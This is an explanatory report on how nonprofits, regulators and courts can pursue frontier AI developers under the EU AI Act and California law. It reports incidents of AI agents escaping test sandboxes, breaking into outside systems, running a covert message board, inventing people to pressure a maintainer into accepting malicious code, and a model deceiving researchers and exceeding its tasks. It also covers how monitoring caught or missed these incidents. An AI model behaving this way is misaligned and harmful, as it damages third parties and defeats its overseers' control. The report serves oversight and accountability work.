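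A nonprofit might be able to file a complaint under Article 89 by becoming a downstream provider. The Act's definition of a provider includes organisations that offer an AI system free of charge. A group that built a simple chatbot on a frontier model and offered it to the European public under its own name would seem to qualify. No group is publicly known to have tried this, and the AI Office might object to a product built mainly to gain the right to complain. Even if it worked, the group would gain only the right to file.

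Article 90 is better suited to catastrophic risk because the scientific panel can alert the Commission without identifying a breach of the law. It needs only reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission chooses the panel's experts, who must be independent of AI developers, and an advocacy group can send them evidence. An alert from the panel would carry more weight than a letter from campaigners, and would partly ease the worry that campaigners are exaggerating for their own reasons. But the panel has no duty to consider outside evidence, and the Commission has no duty to act on an alert.

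The AI Act does not give a nonprofit the right to a decision on its complaint about a frontier developer. If the Commission ignored the complaint, the nonprofit could complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions but cannot order them to do anything.

Some consumer groups have a stronger option. Organisations designated under the EU's directive on representative actions can enforce the AI Act in national courts. They can seek an injunction, without waiting for the AI Office, against a breach that harms or may harm consumers' collective interests. noyb has this designation, but an AI safety group with no record in consumer protection would struggle to get it. It is also uncertain whether a court would treat a poor assessment of catastrophic risk as a harm to consumers.

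Finding evidence is also harder in Europe. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, but the Act does not require them to publish their risk assessments. The best evidence for a European complaint may therefore be a framework or risk summary that the developer published to comply with SB 53.

### How the AI Office will run its cases

In July 2026 the EU gave the Commission exclusive responsibility for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). ChatGPT is in the first group because OpenAI makes both the product and the model. The Commission would presumably be the "relevant" authority for such a product under Article 85, so a group could complain formally to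 the office that also supervises the model.

This arrangement avoids the weakness in the GDPR that let OpenAI escape Italy's fine, because a company cannot move a case away from the Commission by opening an office in another EU country. But complainants have no second authority to turn to if the Commission is slow.

On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft rules for these cases and gave the public four weeks to comment. It plans to adopt them by the end of the year. The draft applies to AI systems, and the Act provides separate procedural rules for the underlying models. The draft covers how a company under investigation can see the evidence against it, how the Commission will protect business secrets, and how long the Commission has to impose and collect a fine, but none of these provisions gives the complainant a role in the case.

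The time limits could still help complainants. The Commission would have five years to impose a fine, but any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a maximum of ten years. A case as slow as Ireland's against Google over location data could still end in a fine. But a long limit also lets the Commission take its time, which doesn't help a group that wants a dangerous product changed quickly.

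Under the draft, a company's outside advisers could see the file but its own staff could not, Rijo reports. This makes it less likely that a manager will discover which employee or customer provided a document. The company may still recognise the source of an allegation from its details when it prepares its defence.

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the rules on file access and time limits. It asks for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment of those involved when the Commission sets time limits. Better protection would probably do little for a group like noyb, which publicises its complaints anyway, but it would matter more to an engineer with an unpublished test result or a company that depends on the model it is reporting.

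## Can nonprofits get a court to stop frontier AI development?

California's frontier AI law gives nonprofits no right to sue, so four American groups are using an older law, the state's Unfair Competition Law. On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court, asking a judge to stop all five companies from building more capable models. The groups have a reasonable chance of persuading a California court to hear the case. They are much less likely to win the order they want, partly because the harms they can prove came from models the order would not affect.

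### What the groups want

The groups ask for two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would bar the companies from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than any they had on the day of filing. The second would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable systems. Under the first order, a company could still release a new model that was only cheaper or faster, although *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) describes a ban on additional models.

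Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiff groups then allege that OpenAI's agents tried to hack a University of New Mexico digital library and got into an Australian government health database. They also allege that Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

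The opening pages of the case against Google, Meta and SpaceX rely on statements by the companies' own people. Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper described harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The groups also quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Their most useful quotation may be from the document Anthropic filed on 10 November for its planned share sale, in which it warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. A judge may take this warning more seriously than an interview, because a company can be liable for misleading investors in such a document. But lawyers also list every conceivable risk in these documents.

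The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and the groups rely on the first two categories. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, and courts have often let plaintiffs base claims on laws that only officials could otherwise enforce. The groups appear to be relying on public nuisance law. Associated Press' *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) reports their claim that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property, such as computer systems. This claim closely follows California's definition of a nuisance.

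"Unfair" is vaguer, and California's appeals courts disagree about how to test for it. Some weigh a practice's harm against its benefits, some require a link to a policy the legislature has adopted, and others use the FTC's definition of unfairness.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: deploying systems that hack other people's computers, deploying systems that can escape their developers' control, deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks, letting AI improve itself, and developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The list includes both acts that are plainly illegal when a person commits them and research that no statute forbids.

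None of the companies had filed a response by 13 November, so any account of their defence is a prediction based on earlier cases. News outlets have reported no ruling since.

### How a nonprofit claims a loss

Until 2004, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial breaches, and voters responded by passing Proposition 64. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an "injury in fact" and "lost money or property" as a result of the unfair practice.

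The groups say they had to divert resources from planned work to address the harms threatened by each company's models.

The California Supreme Court accepted staff time as a loss of money or property in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had pressed doctors in its network not to refer patients to outside providers. The association, which represents doctors, spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours of staff time investigating the policy and advising its members. The court held that this time had economic value and counted as a loss, even though the policy was aimed at doctors rather than the association.

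The ruling applies only if the group had a genuine mission before the dispute and the practice threatens that mission. The group must also have spent money or staff time responding, not counting the costs of preparing the lawsuit.

Public Citizen has campaigned for consumers since 1971, so it can easily show an earlier mission. EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable shifted resources from other work to address AI risks, which is close to what the doctors' association did. The Alliance for Secure AI has a harder case because the dangers of AI are its main subject, so the companies could argue that it has just been doing its planned work. But the case can continue if one of the four qualifies.

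The plaintiffs must also connect their loss to each defendant. If their staff spent the time on break-ins by OpenAI's agents, Meta can reply that its models didn't cause the loss.

### Why the groups sued in a state court

The same argument would probably fail in a federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. The associations said they had spent heavily on studies, petitions and public education in response to the rules. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against the action it is challenging.

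The Court had to explain why it had let a fair housing group sue in 1982. The group ran a counselling service for people looking for homes, and a landlord had interfered directly with that work by giving the group's staff false information about vacant flats. An advocacy organisation that chooses to spend money opposing a company has no such injury.

Federal standing rules do not bind California's courts, and a trial judge in San Francisco has to follow *Aetna*. The companies' best argument comes from Proposition 64, in which voters declared that they wanted to stop suits brought without a client who had been injured "under the standing requirements of the United States Constitution". If that phrase ties state law to federal law, the companies can argue that the 2024 decision has undermined *Aetna*. The groups can answer that California's highest court has already interpreted the proposition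 and that only that court can revise its interpretation. The groups will probably win this point in the trial court, but it could seriously threaten their case on appeal.

Moving the case to federal court might not help the companies. If a federal court finds that the plaintiff in a case moved from state court lacks standing, it normally has to send the case back rather than dismiss it.

A plaintiff whose computers an AI agent had broken into would avoid most of these difficulties. Hugging Face or the University of New Mexico could point to its own repair costs. But a company that works with AI developers, or a university that buys their products, may not want to ask a judge to shut down the developers' research.

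### Does a risk count as a harm?

The groups answer in the complaint that frontier systems are "already autonomously breaking the law and causing harm", and that the danger will grow with the models' abilities because nobody can reliably control them. They can also rely on the wording of the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge stop a practice that a company "proposes to engage in", so they do not have to wait for a catastrophe.

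The companies' best answer is to accept that the break-ins happened but deny that they justify a halt. OpenAI could say that its agents reached Hugging Face because the test environment was badly secured, and that the remedy is a better test environment. The requested order also doesn't fit the incidents well, because the models responsible existed before 12 November and the companies could go on running them under it.

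The groups have to rely on predictions to justify a ban on more capable models. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds their evidence of control problems substantial but objects that they treat an incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. He points out that people use aircraft and drugs even though nobody can predict their every behaviour. The groups could reply that a regulator must first approve aircraft and drugs, while frontier models need no such approval in the United States.

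In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2010 and held that a "speculative fear of future harm" was not an injury. The AI groups have a better case because some of the executives who run the AI companies say their technology might kill everyone, whereas the physicists at the collider said it was safe. Even so, a judge is unlikely to accept Amodei's 25% as a measurement. It is one person's estimate, and a future that goes "really, really badly" could include disasters that this order would not prevent.

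Judges also weigh a nuisance against the usefulness of the activity that causes it. The companies could quote the California Attorney General's Office, which accepts in its suit against OpenAI that AI has "great potential to achieve scientific breakthroughs".

### Could a judge define and supervise a halt?

An injunction has to be clear enough for the company to know what would violate it. "More capable" is unclear, because a new model may be better than the last one at writing code and worse at chemistry. The starting point is also uncertain. If "most capable systems" includes unreleased models, only the companies know what those can do. If each company has to stop at its own level, the order would preserve the leader's advantage.

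The groups could suggest a limit on the computing power used in training, which is the measure California's legislature used to define a frontier developer. That would be easier to check, but a developer can also improve a model by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem.

The ban on AI-run research looks narrower, and a judge could grant it without the other. But the word "autonomously" is hard to apply. An engineer who approves a hundred experiments proposed by an AI system is still formally in charge, and the judge would need to decide whether the system is doing the research autonomously.

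California judges can decline an unfair competition case that would require them to act as regulators. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), residents complained that nursing homes provided too few hours of care. An appeals court declined to check staffing levels, which it thought was the state health department's job. The companies will probably cite cases like this one. The groups' best reply is that no department is responsible for deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to build, so the judge has no agency to defer to. A judge could also appoint an expert to monitor compliance, as American courts have done with prisons.

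A 1980s lawsuit over genetic engineering suggests that a court may stop a single experiment but not a whole field of research. In 1983 the Foundation on Economic Trends, a small advocacy group, challenged a plan by University of California scientists to spray modified bacteria on potato plants to protect them from frost. In 1984 a judge stopped the experiment and barred the National Institutes of Health, a federal agency, from approving any other release of modified organisms. The next year an appeals court upheld the order against the experiment but cancelled the broader one. The scientists ran their test in 1987, after a delay of about three years. The group could rely on a federal law that required the agency to study the environmental effects before approving a release, and the AI groups have no similar law.

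Florida has asked for an order that a judge could supervise more easily. In September, according to Bot Mutiny, the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge would only have to check that the overseer was in place, not compare the abilities of two models. That request was still pending in mid-November. Florida's original requests, listed in EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, mostly concerned how OpenAI markets ChatGPT and handles children's data.

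OpenAI told Reuters that it had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing. The timing does not prove that Florida caused the pause. But the pause helps the nonprofits by making it harder for OpenAI to tell a judge that an order to stop such training is impossible to follow, since it has already identified its most capable models and stopped training them.

### What the law lets a judge order

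The attorney general is suing OpenAI under the same law in the same court, but he can seek more remedies than the nonprofits can.

| Under the Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Must show a loss of its own | No | Yes |
| Injunction | Yes | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation | Yes | No |
| Damages | No | No |
| Must post security for an order before trial | No | Yes |

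Rijo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*, reports that the attorney general wants $2,500 per violation and court orders on how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the penalties would total $200,000. Counting every customer whom OpenAI misled about its safeguards could produce a far larger sum, but the orders on testing are likely to affect OpenAI more.

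Posting security is a bigger problem for the nonprofits. A full trial could take years, and the companies may build several generations of models before it ends. The groups could ask for a temporary halt, but California law requires a private plaintiff to post security, which guarantees compensation if the order proves to have been wrong. In the week of the suit, Anthropic set terms for a share offering worth up to $64.35 billion, EconoTimes reported. No advocacy group could cover the losses from halting the main business of one such company, let alone five, so the halt would be possible only if a judge set the security far below the possible loss.

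The companies may also argue that the legislature has already chosen to allow frontier AI development. A plaintiff cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that another law clearly permits, and SB 53 lets companies develop frontier models as long as they disclose certain things. The groups have the stronger position on this point, because a law that adds duties to an activity does not approve every way of carrying it out. The companies' better argument is that a judge can forbid hacking without forbidding the development of a model that might be good at it. The groups would then have to prove that nothing less than a halt would prevent the unlawful conduct.

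### Federal law and free speech

Congress has passed no law that stops states from regulating frontier AI. The companies could cite Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026 to promote "advanced AI" innovation and security, but an executive order cannot normally override state law by itself. This one also doesn't define its central term, "covered frontier models", as Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) points out. The voluntary accord of 29 September is an even weaker basis for overriding state law.

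A more promising defence is that one California judge should not set technology policy for the whole country. The Constitution limits how far a state can burden business elsewhere, and the companies train models in several states. The groups could cite *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most affected farms were in other states. But that ban applied only to pork sold in California, whereas a halt to development would apply everywhere.

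Another federal law could help the groups. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September suit accusing four of the companies of harming their subscribers by illegally coordinating a slowdown. Companies that slow down because a judge ordered them to are not conspiring. An injunction could therefore allow executives who say they want a slower pace to slow down lawfully, without fear that a rival in the case will carry on. A settlement in which the five companies agreed on a pace among themselves would be more open to legal challenge.

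The companies can argue on free speech grounds that a model produces words, so an order against future models would silence speech before anyone has heard it, which American courts seldom allow. The groups' best answer is that the order would depend on what a model can do, not on the opinions it expresses, and that breaking into a database is not speech. The judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech, but her decision does not bind a California court. Free speech is a stronger defence against a ban on all development than against an order to secure a test environment.

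### What the suit could achieve without a win

The groups could get documents long before a verdict. In a California court, a plaintiff can demand them within days of serving the lawsuit, although the companies will probably ask the judge to delay this until after ruling on whether the case can proceed. Test results, incident logs and records of internal safety debates would help the groups prove that the companies cannot control their models. Other plaintiffs and legislators could also use these documents if the judge lets the groups make them public. Companies usually ask for secrecy, and judges often grant it for technical information.

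The attorney general has found such records hard to get. He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The nonprofits should expect at least as much resistance, and they have less money to fight it.

The nonprofits might also win part of what they want. A judge who refused to halt development could still order a company to keep test models off the internet, report escapes promptly or admit an outside monitor. Such an order would fit the proven incidents much better than a halt. But the attorney general is already seeking orders on OpenAI's testing and need not prove a loss of his own, so he may obtain them first. The nonprofits' suit is most useful against the four companies he has not sued.

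Losing such a case could hurt groups that have nothing to do with AI. Consumer, health and environmental organisations would find it harder to sue under the Unfair Competition Law if the companies persuaded the California Supreme Court to narrow *Aetna*.

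## Which risks can complainants not see or not reach in time?

The nonprofits suing to halt AI development begin their complaint with the attack on Hugging Face, which the public knows about because OpenAI announced it in July 2026. Groups that complain about frontier models often depend on the companies for evidence. Even when a group has evidence, the model may not have hurt anyone yet, the company may replace it before any order arrives, or the developer may be out of the regulator's reach.

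### Who brought the incidents of 2026 to light?

Users can see when a chatbot poses as a therapist, but a model still in training has no outside users, so its failures usually appear only in records that the company's staff can read. Government scrutiny doesn't necessarily make those failures visible to outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had to go through a voluntary federal review, but the details of the process were not public.

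The fullest public account of a serious incident came from a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers. They found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

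The institute published its report a week later. In October it released a further analysis, AISI (2026), on the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so outsiders could compare two accounts of the same events. But AISI could see the behaviour only because the companies had given it their models with some safeguards switched off, a kind of access that no advocacy group has.

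OpenAI's own monitoring caught a less serious failure on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and announced the pause on 25 September. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the company to keep the pause in place until independent oversight existed. OpenAI has since said the pause ended on 1 October, so the lawmakers apparently made their request four weeks after it was over.

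Also in September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed this (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The newspaper reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests (summarised in Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

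The table adds other serious incidents that became public in 2026. The Meta case comes from *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Representative Lieu's office, 2026).

| Incident | Who made it public | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board (May) | Two outside researchers | They searched the open web |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (July) | OpenAI | Hugging Face alerted the company |
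| Anthropic's models reached outside systems during tests (disclosed July and August) | Anthropic | It reviewed its test records |
| Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people in a British test (July) | AISI | Its security staff noticed unusual data transfers |
| A Meta model in development hacked an outside system (disclosed August) | Meta | Company disclosure |
| An OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions (September) | OpenAI | Its monitoring system raised an alert |
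| GPT-6.1 Astra failed safety tests (September) | *Wall Street Journal* and OpenAI | Press report, then confirmation |
| OpenAI's agents affected more than 100 outside organisations (announced around 1 October) | OpenAI | It alerted the organisations |

No civil society filing appears to have revealed any of these incidents. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) writes that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is nearly right, but the British test and the German wiki are exceptions.

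The wiki is the more encouraging exception for advocacy groups because nobody needed special access to find it. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two researchers found 15,000 edits. OpenAI already knew about the incident and had not disclosed it. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then acknowledged the incident. A group with technical staff could do similar searches and attach the results to a complaint. But this works only if a model leaves traces in public. Outsiders will find nothing if it deceives its developer on the developer's own computers.

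Even victims may not notice an incident. Two companies affected by Anthropic's tests found out only when Anthropic told them, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper. The table also omits undisclosed incidents. OpenAI has admitted to California's attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, and the public knows the details of only a few of those cases.

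After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two nonprofits to examine what had happened: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It gave them only six days. METR published a detailed report in late August. In a letter the next month, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited new reporting that OpenAI might have limited the audit and that the operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. Outsiders cannot easily judge these claims because they would need records that the auditors themselves may not have received.

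### What published documents leave out

Companies' own publications fill part of the gap. The Midas Project based its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex entirely on OpenAI's safety framework and system card.

Outside complaints are a weaker check on models that are never released. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed its safety tests, so that duty never applied, and the public has a right to less information about it than about a model that passed. If OpenAI kept using the model internally, it would have to include the risks in its confidential summaries to the state, which advocacy groups cannot obtain.

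Most safety groups would have wanted OpenAI to hold the model back, and it did so without a complaint prompting it. But outsiders can't tell how close the decision was, or whether an earlier model with similar faults had passed.

Complainants can also find it hard to tell which promises bind a company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models regulated under the EU AI Act and overlaps with the company's older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the older document "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk" and can describe practices that go beyond what the law requires. A company with two such documents could answer a complaint by arguing that the stricter promise was voluntary. California's ban on misleading statements might still apply, but the complainant would have one more point to prove.

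### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can see what published documents leave out. In 2024 more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a "right to warn" the public. They wrote that AI companies had only weak duties to share information about risks with governments, "and none with civil society" (excerpted in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers*, 2024). SB 53 has since required companies to publish some information, but employees still know far more than the public.

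The Hugging Face attack shows how valuable employees' knowledge could be. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the *New York Times*. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. A group that knew about this exchange could have complained before the attack, but the public learned of the exchange from a newspaper afterwards.

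On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

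OpenAI attributes the dismissals to a "breach of trust". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its policies on handling information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not publicly explained what each person did. Constantin reports that the company checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

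The three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI's stated reason, given only verbally, was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang says the company's reason was that Wang had opened an executive's email. Wang also says OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting and its IT staff had not acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to their joint letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

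The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company has good reason to protect the design of its systems, and at least some of the information reportedly concerned OpenAI's infrastructure. But OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, which required someone to talk to METR's investigators. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to resolve, because texts that might support either side may no longer exist.

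The dismissals could discourage other employees from contacting outside safety groups, even if OpenAI was justified. Staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs after such contact, but they don't know exactly what they did wrong, so a cautious employee will probably avoid it altogether. The three researchers also worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

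American law gives these employees little help. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise concerns inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Bullock added that disclosures to outside safety groups probably should not have that protection. An engineer with a worrying test result is therefore safer taking it to the attorney general than to the Midas Project. The attorney general may well investigate, but advocacy groups can't use the result in a complaint unless the attorney general makes it public.

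### Can a small complaint uncover a larger failure?

An investigator who starts with a minor problem can find a serious one. At AISI, one security alert led staff to review all 122 runs, and they found 19 unsanctioned actions instead of one. California's attorney general began with the attacks OpenAI had disclosed and got the company to admit to more than 80 losses of control.

Both had access to internal records, which an advocacy group can get only through a lawsuit or a regulator. Michael Lines's suit against OpenAI could produce such records because he claims, among other things, that the company rushed its safety tests. If the case reaches discovery, his lawyers can ask for records of those tests, which might reveal problems unrelated to mental health. But the judge could limit the request to records relevant to his injury, or OpenAI could settle before handing anything over.

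A wider search may also find nothing new. After its models reached outside systems during tests, Anthropic used Claude to examine 9.2 million records that an initial scan had flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring if the search was thorough, but Claude did much of the checking, and nobody outside the company has repeated it.

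### A risk without a victim

A catastrophic risk can be large for a country but tiny for each person in it. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million Americans. That averages out to 100 deaths, but in a country of 340 million, it raises each person's risk of death by only about one in 3.4 million. If a defective car killed 100 people, their families would have reason to sue. Before the disaster, nobody has more than a very small personal stake in the model's risk, and courts are reluctant to treat that as an injury.

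Regulators and attorneys general can act without an injured plaintiff, so a complaint to them partly avoids this problem. The FTC's definition of unfairness covers injury that a practice is likely to cause. But a company would argue that one chance in 10,000 is not "likely", and the complainant would first have to show where that number came from. Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe the way an engineer can estimate how often a brake will fail.

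Smaller incidents do create ordinary victims. OpenAI alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity", and any of them that had to repair a system or investigate a break-in could show a loss of its own. Those organisations would be good first candidates for a group looking for a client. Their claim would be strongest against the practice that allowed the break-in, such as a badly isolated test environment, and much weaker against a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, such as help with a biological weapon.

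### How many models arrive before a remedy?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its next flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, about two months later in mid-November, even though it cancelled one in between. Few complaints have produced a binding remedy in less than a year.

The YouTube complaint, one of the clearest successes at the FTC, took 21 months to end personalised advertisements on children's videos. At one flagship every two months, OpenAI would release about ten more models in that time. Two months may be an unusually short gap, but 21 months is also long enough for a whole new generation. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra followed 13 months later.

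| Case | Change | Months from filing | Flagship releases at one every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| noyb on Meta's AI training (2024) | Temporary pause | Less than 1 | 0 |
| Raine v. OpenAI (2025) | Parental controls | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Fair housing suit against Facebook (2018) | Settlement on advertising tools | 12 | 6 |
| YouTube and children's data (2018) | No personalised advertisements on children's videos | 21 | About 10 |
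| ACLU v. Clearview (2020) | Ban on private customers | 24 | 12 |
| noyb on Meta's advertising (2018) | Choice between advertising and payment | 66 | 33 |

The two fastest changes, parental controls and a pause in using European posts, were voluntary, and neither stopped the company from building a model. Both were far smaller concessions than holding back a flagship product would have been.

Complainants can partly get around the delay by challenging a company's practices rather than a particular model. The FTC's order over Google Buzz also covered Google's later products, and the agency used it to fine the company over Safari. An order about how a developer isolates and monitors its test models could still matter ten releases later. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI in October, its new monitors flagged the Hugging Face attack more than 30 hours ahead when the company replayed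 it. No regulator could handle a complaint in 30 hours, but a complaint about poor monitoring filed a year earlier might have led OpenAI to install such monitors before the attack.

Orders about practices can also go out of date. AISI had long allowed its test agents onto the open internet, and it admits it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. A court order based on the safety methods of 2024 might have allowed the same access.

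### When a remedy comes after the harm

Most remedies that complainants have won depend on the company being able to correct its mistake. Facebook can change a setting, and a bank can pay someone it has wronged. But if an AI model helps someone release a dangerous virus, ordering the company to stop will not contain the outbreak.

The prospect of damages might still make a company careful beforehand, but it deters less once the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay. A developer that would go bankrupt after a $500 billion disaster has little more to lose from a $5 trillion one. Insurance may not cover the difference, as Anthropic has warned its investors. The class action against Clearview was also limited by what the company could pay, on a much smaller scale.

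Near misses may still give complainants a chance to act before a disaster. The British test was a near miss because a human maintainer caught the malicious code. AISI concluded that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". Companies have also improved after such warnings. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack days later, from the victim. In September, its monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes of the agent getting around the internet restrictions, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报.

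OpenAI made that improvement after its own failure and without being ordered to, so it is better evidence for learning from accidents than for complaints. The September agent also broke out even though its training already penalised such escapes. Some catastrophes may not be preceded by a useful near miss. A model may give expert help with a weapon in a private conversation, and the first visible sign could be the attack.

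A court can sometimes intervene before any harm occurs. One did so in 1984 over genetically modified bacteria, but a law required officials to study the dangers first. A group that complains about a frontier model today usually has to provide its own proof of the danger.

### Foreign developers and downloadable models

European regulators have apparently collected none of their fines from Clearview, which is based in the United States. An American or European group that complains about a Chinese developer may face the same difficulty. In January 2025, soon after a complaint from Euroconsumers, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

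Such an order can still make a foreign product harder to get. Regulators can pressure the app stores that distribute it, the cloud companies that host it and the local businesses that build on it. Those companies usually have offices and assets within the regulator's reach. This could work fairly well against a chatbot that needs millions of ordinary users, but less well against a small group planning an attack, which doesn't need an app store.

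DeepSeek also lets anyone download the weights of its models. Someone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and pass it on. If a court ordered the developer to withdraw the model, existing copies would keep working. The same would be true if an American company published its weights. A complaint therefore has to arrive before publication to prevent misuse, but outsiders may not learn how the model performed in safety tests until the day they can download it.

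For now, this limit matters less for the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and are based in California, where the attorney general and the courts can reach them. But if downloadable models match the best private ones within a year or so, an order against a Californian company would only delay the spread of a dangerous capability. The delay could still be valuable if governments, hospitals and software companies used it to prepare.

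## Who pays for complaints, who picks the targets, and how do companies respond?

noyb, the Vienna group behind some of Europe's largest privacy fines, spent €1.28 million in 2025. Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta, which began with a complaint from noyb's founder, would cover that spending for more than 900 years. Groups that complain about AI companies have very little money compared with the companies, so they can bring only a few cases. A company that takes them to court can also use up money and time they need for complaints.

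### Small groups and their funders

noyb's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists twenty staff, ten of them on the legal team. They filed 21 complaints that year and had 460 cases pending at the end of it. Ireland's DPC, which handles only some of those cases, had 295 staff. Max Schrems runs noyb unpaid.

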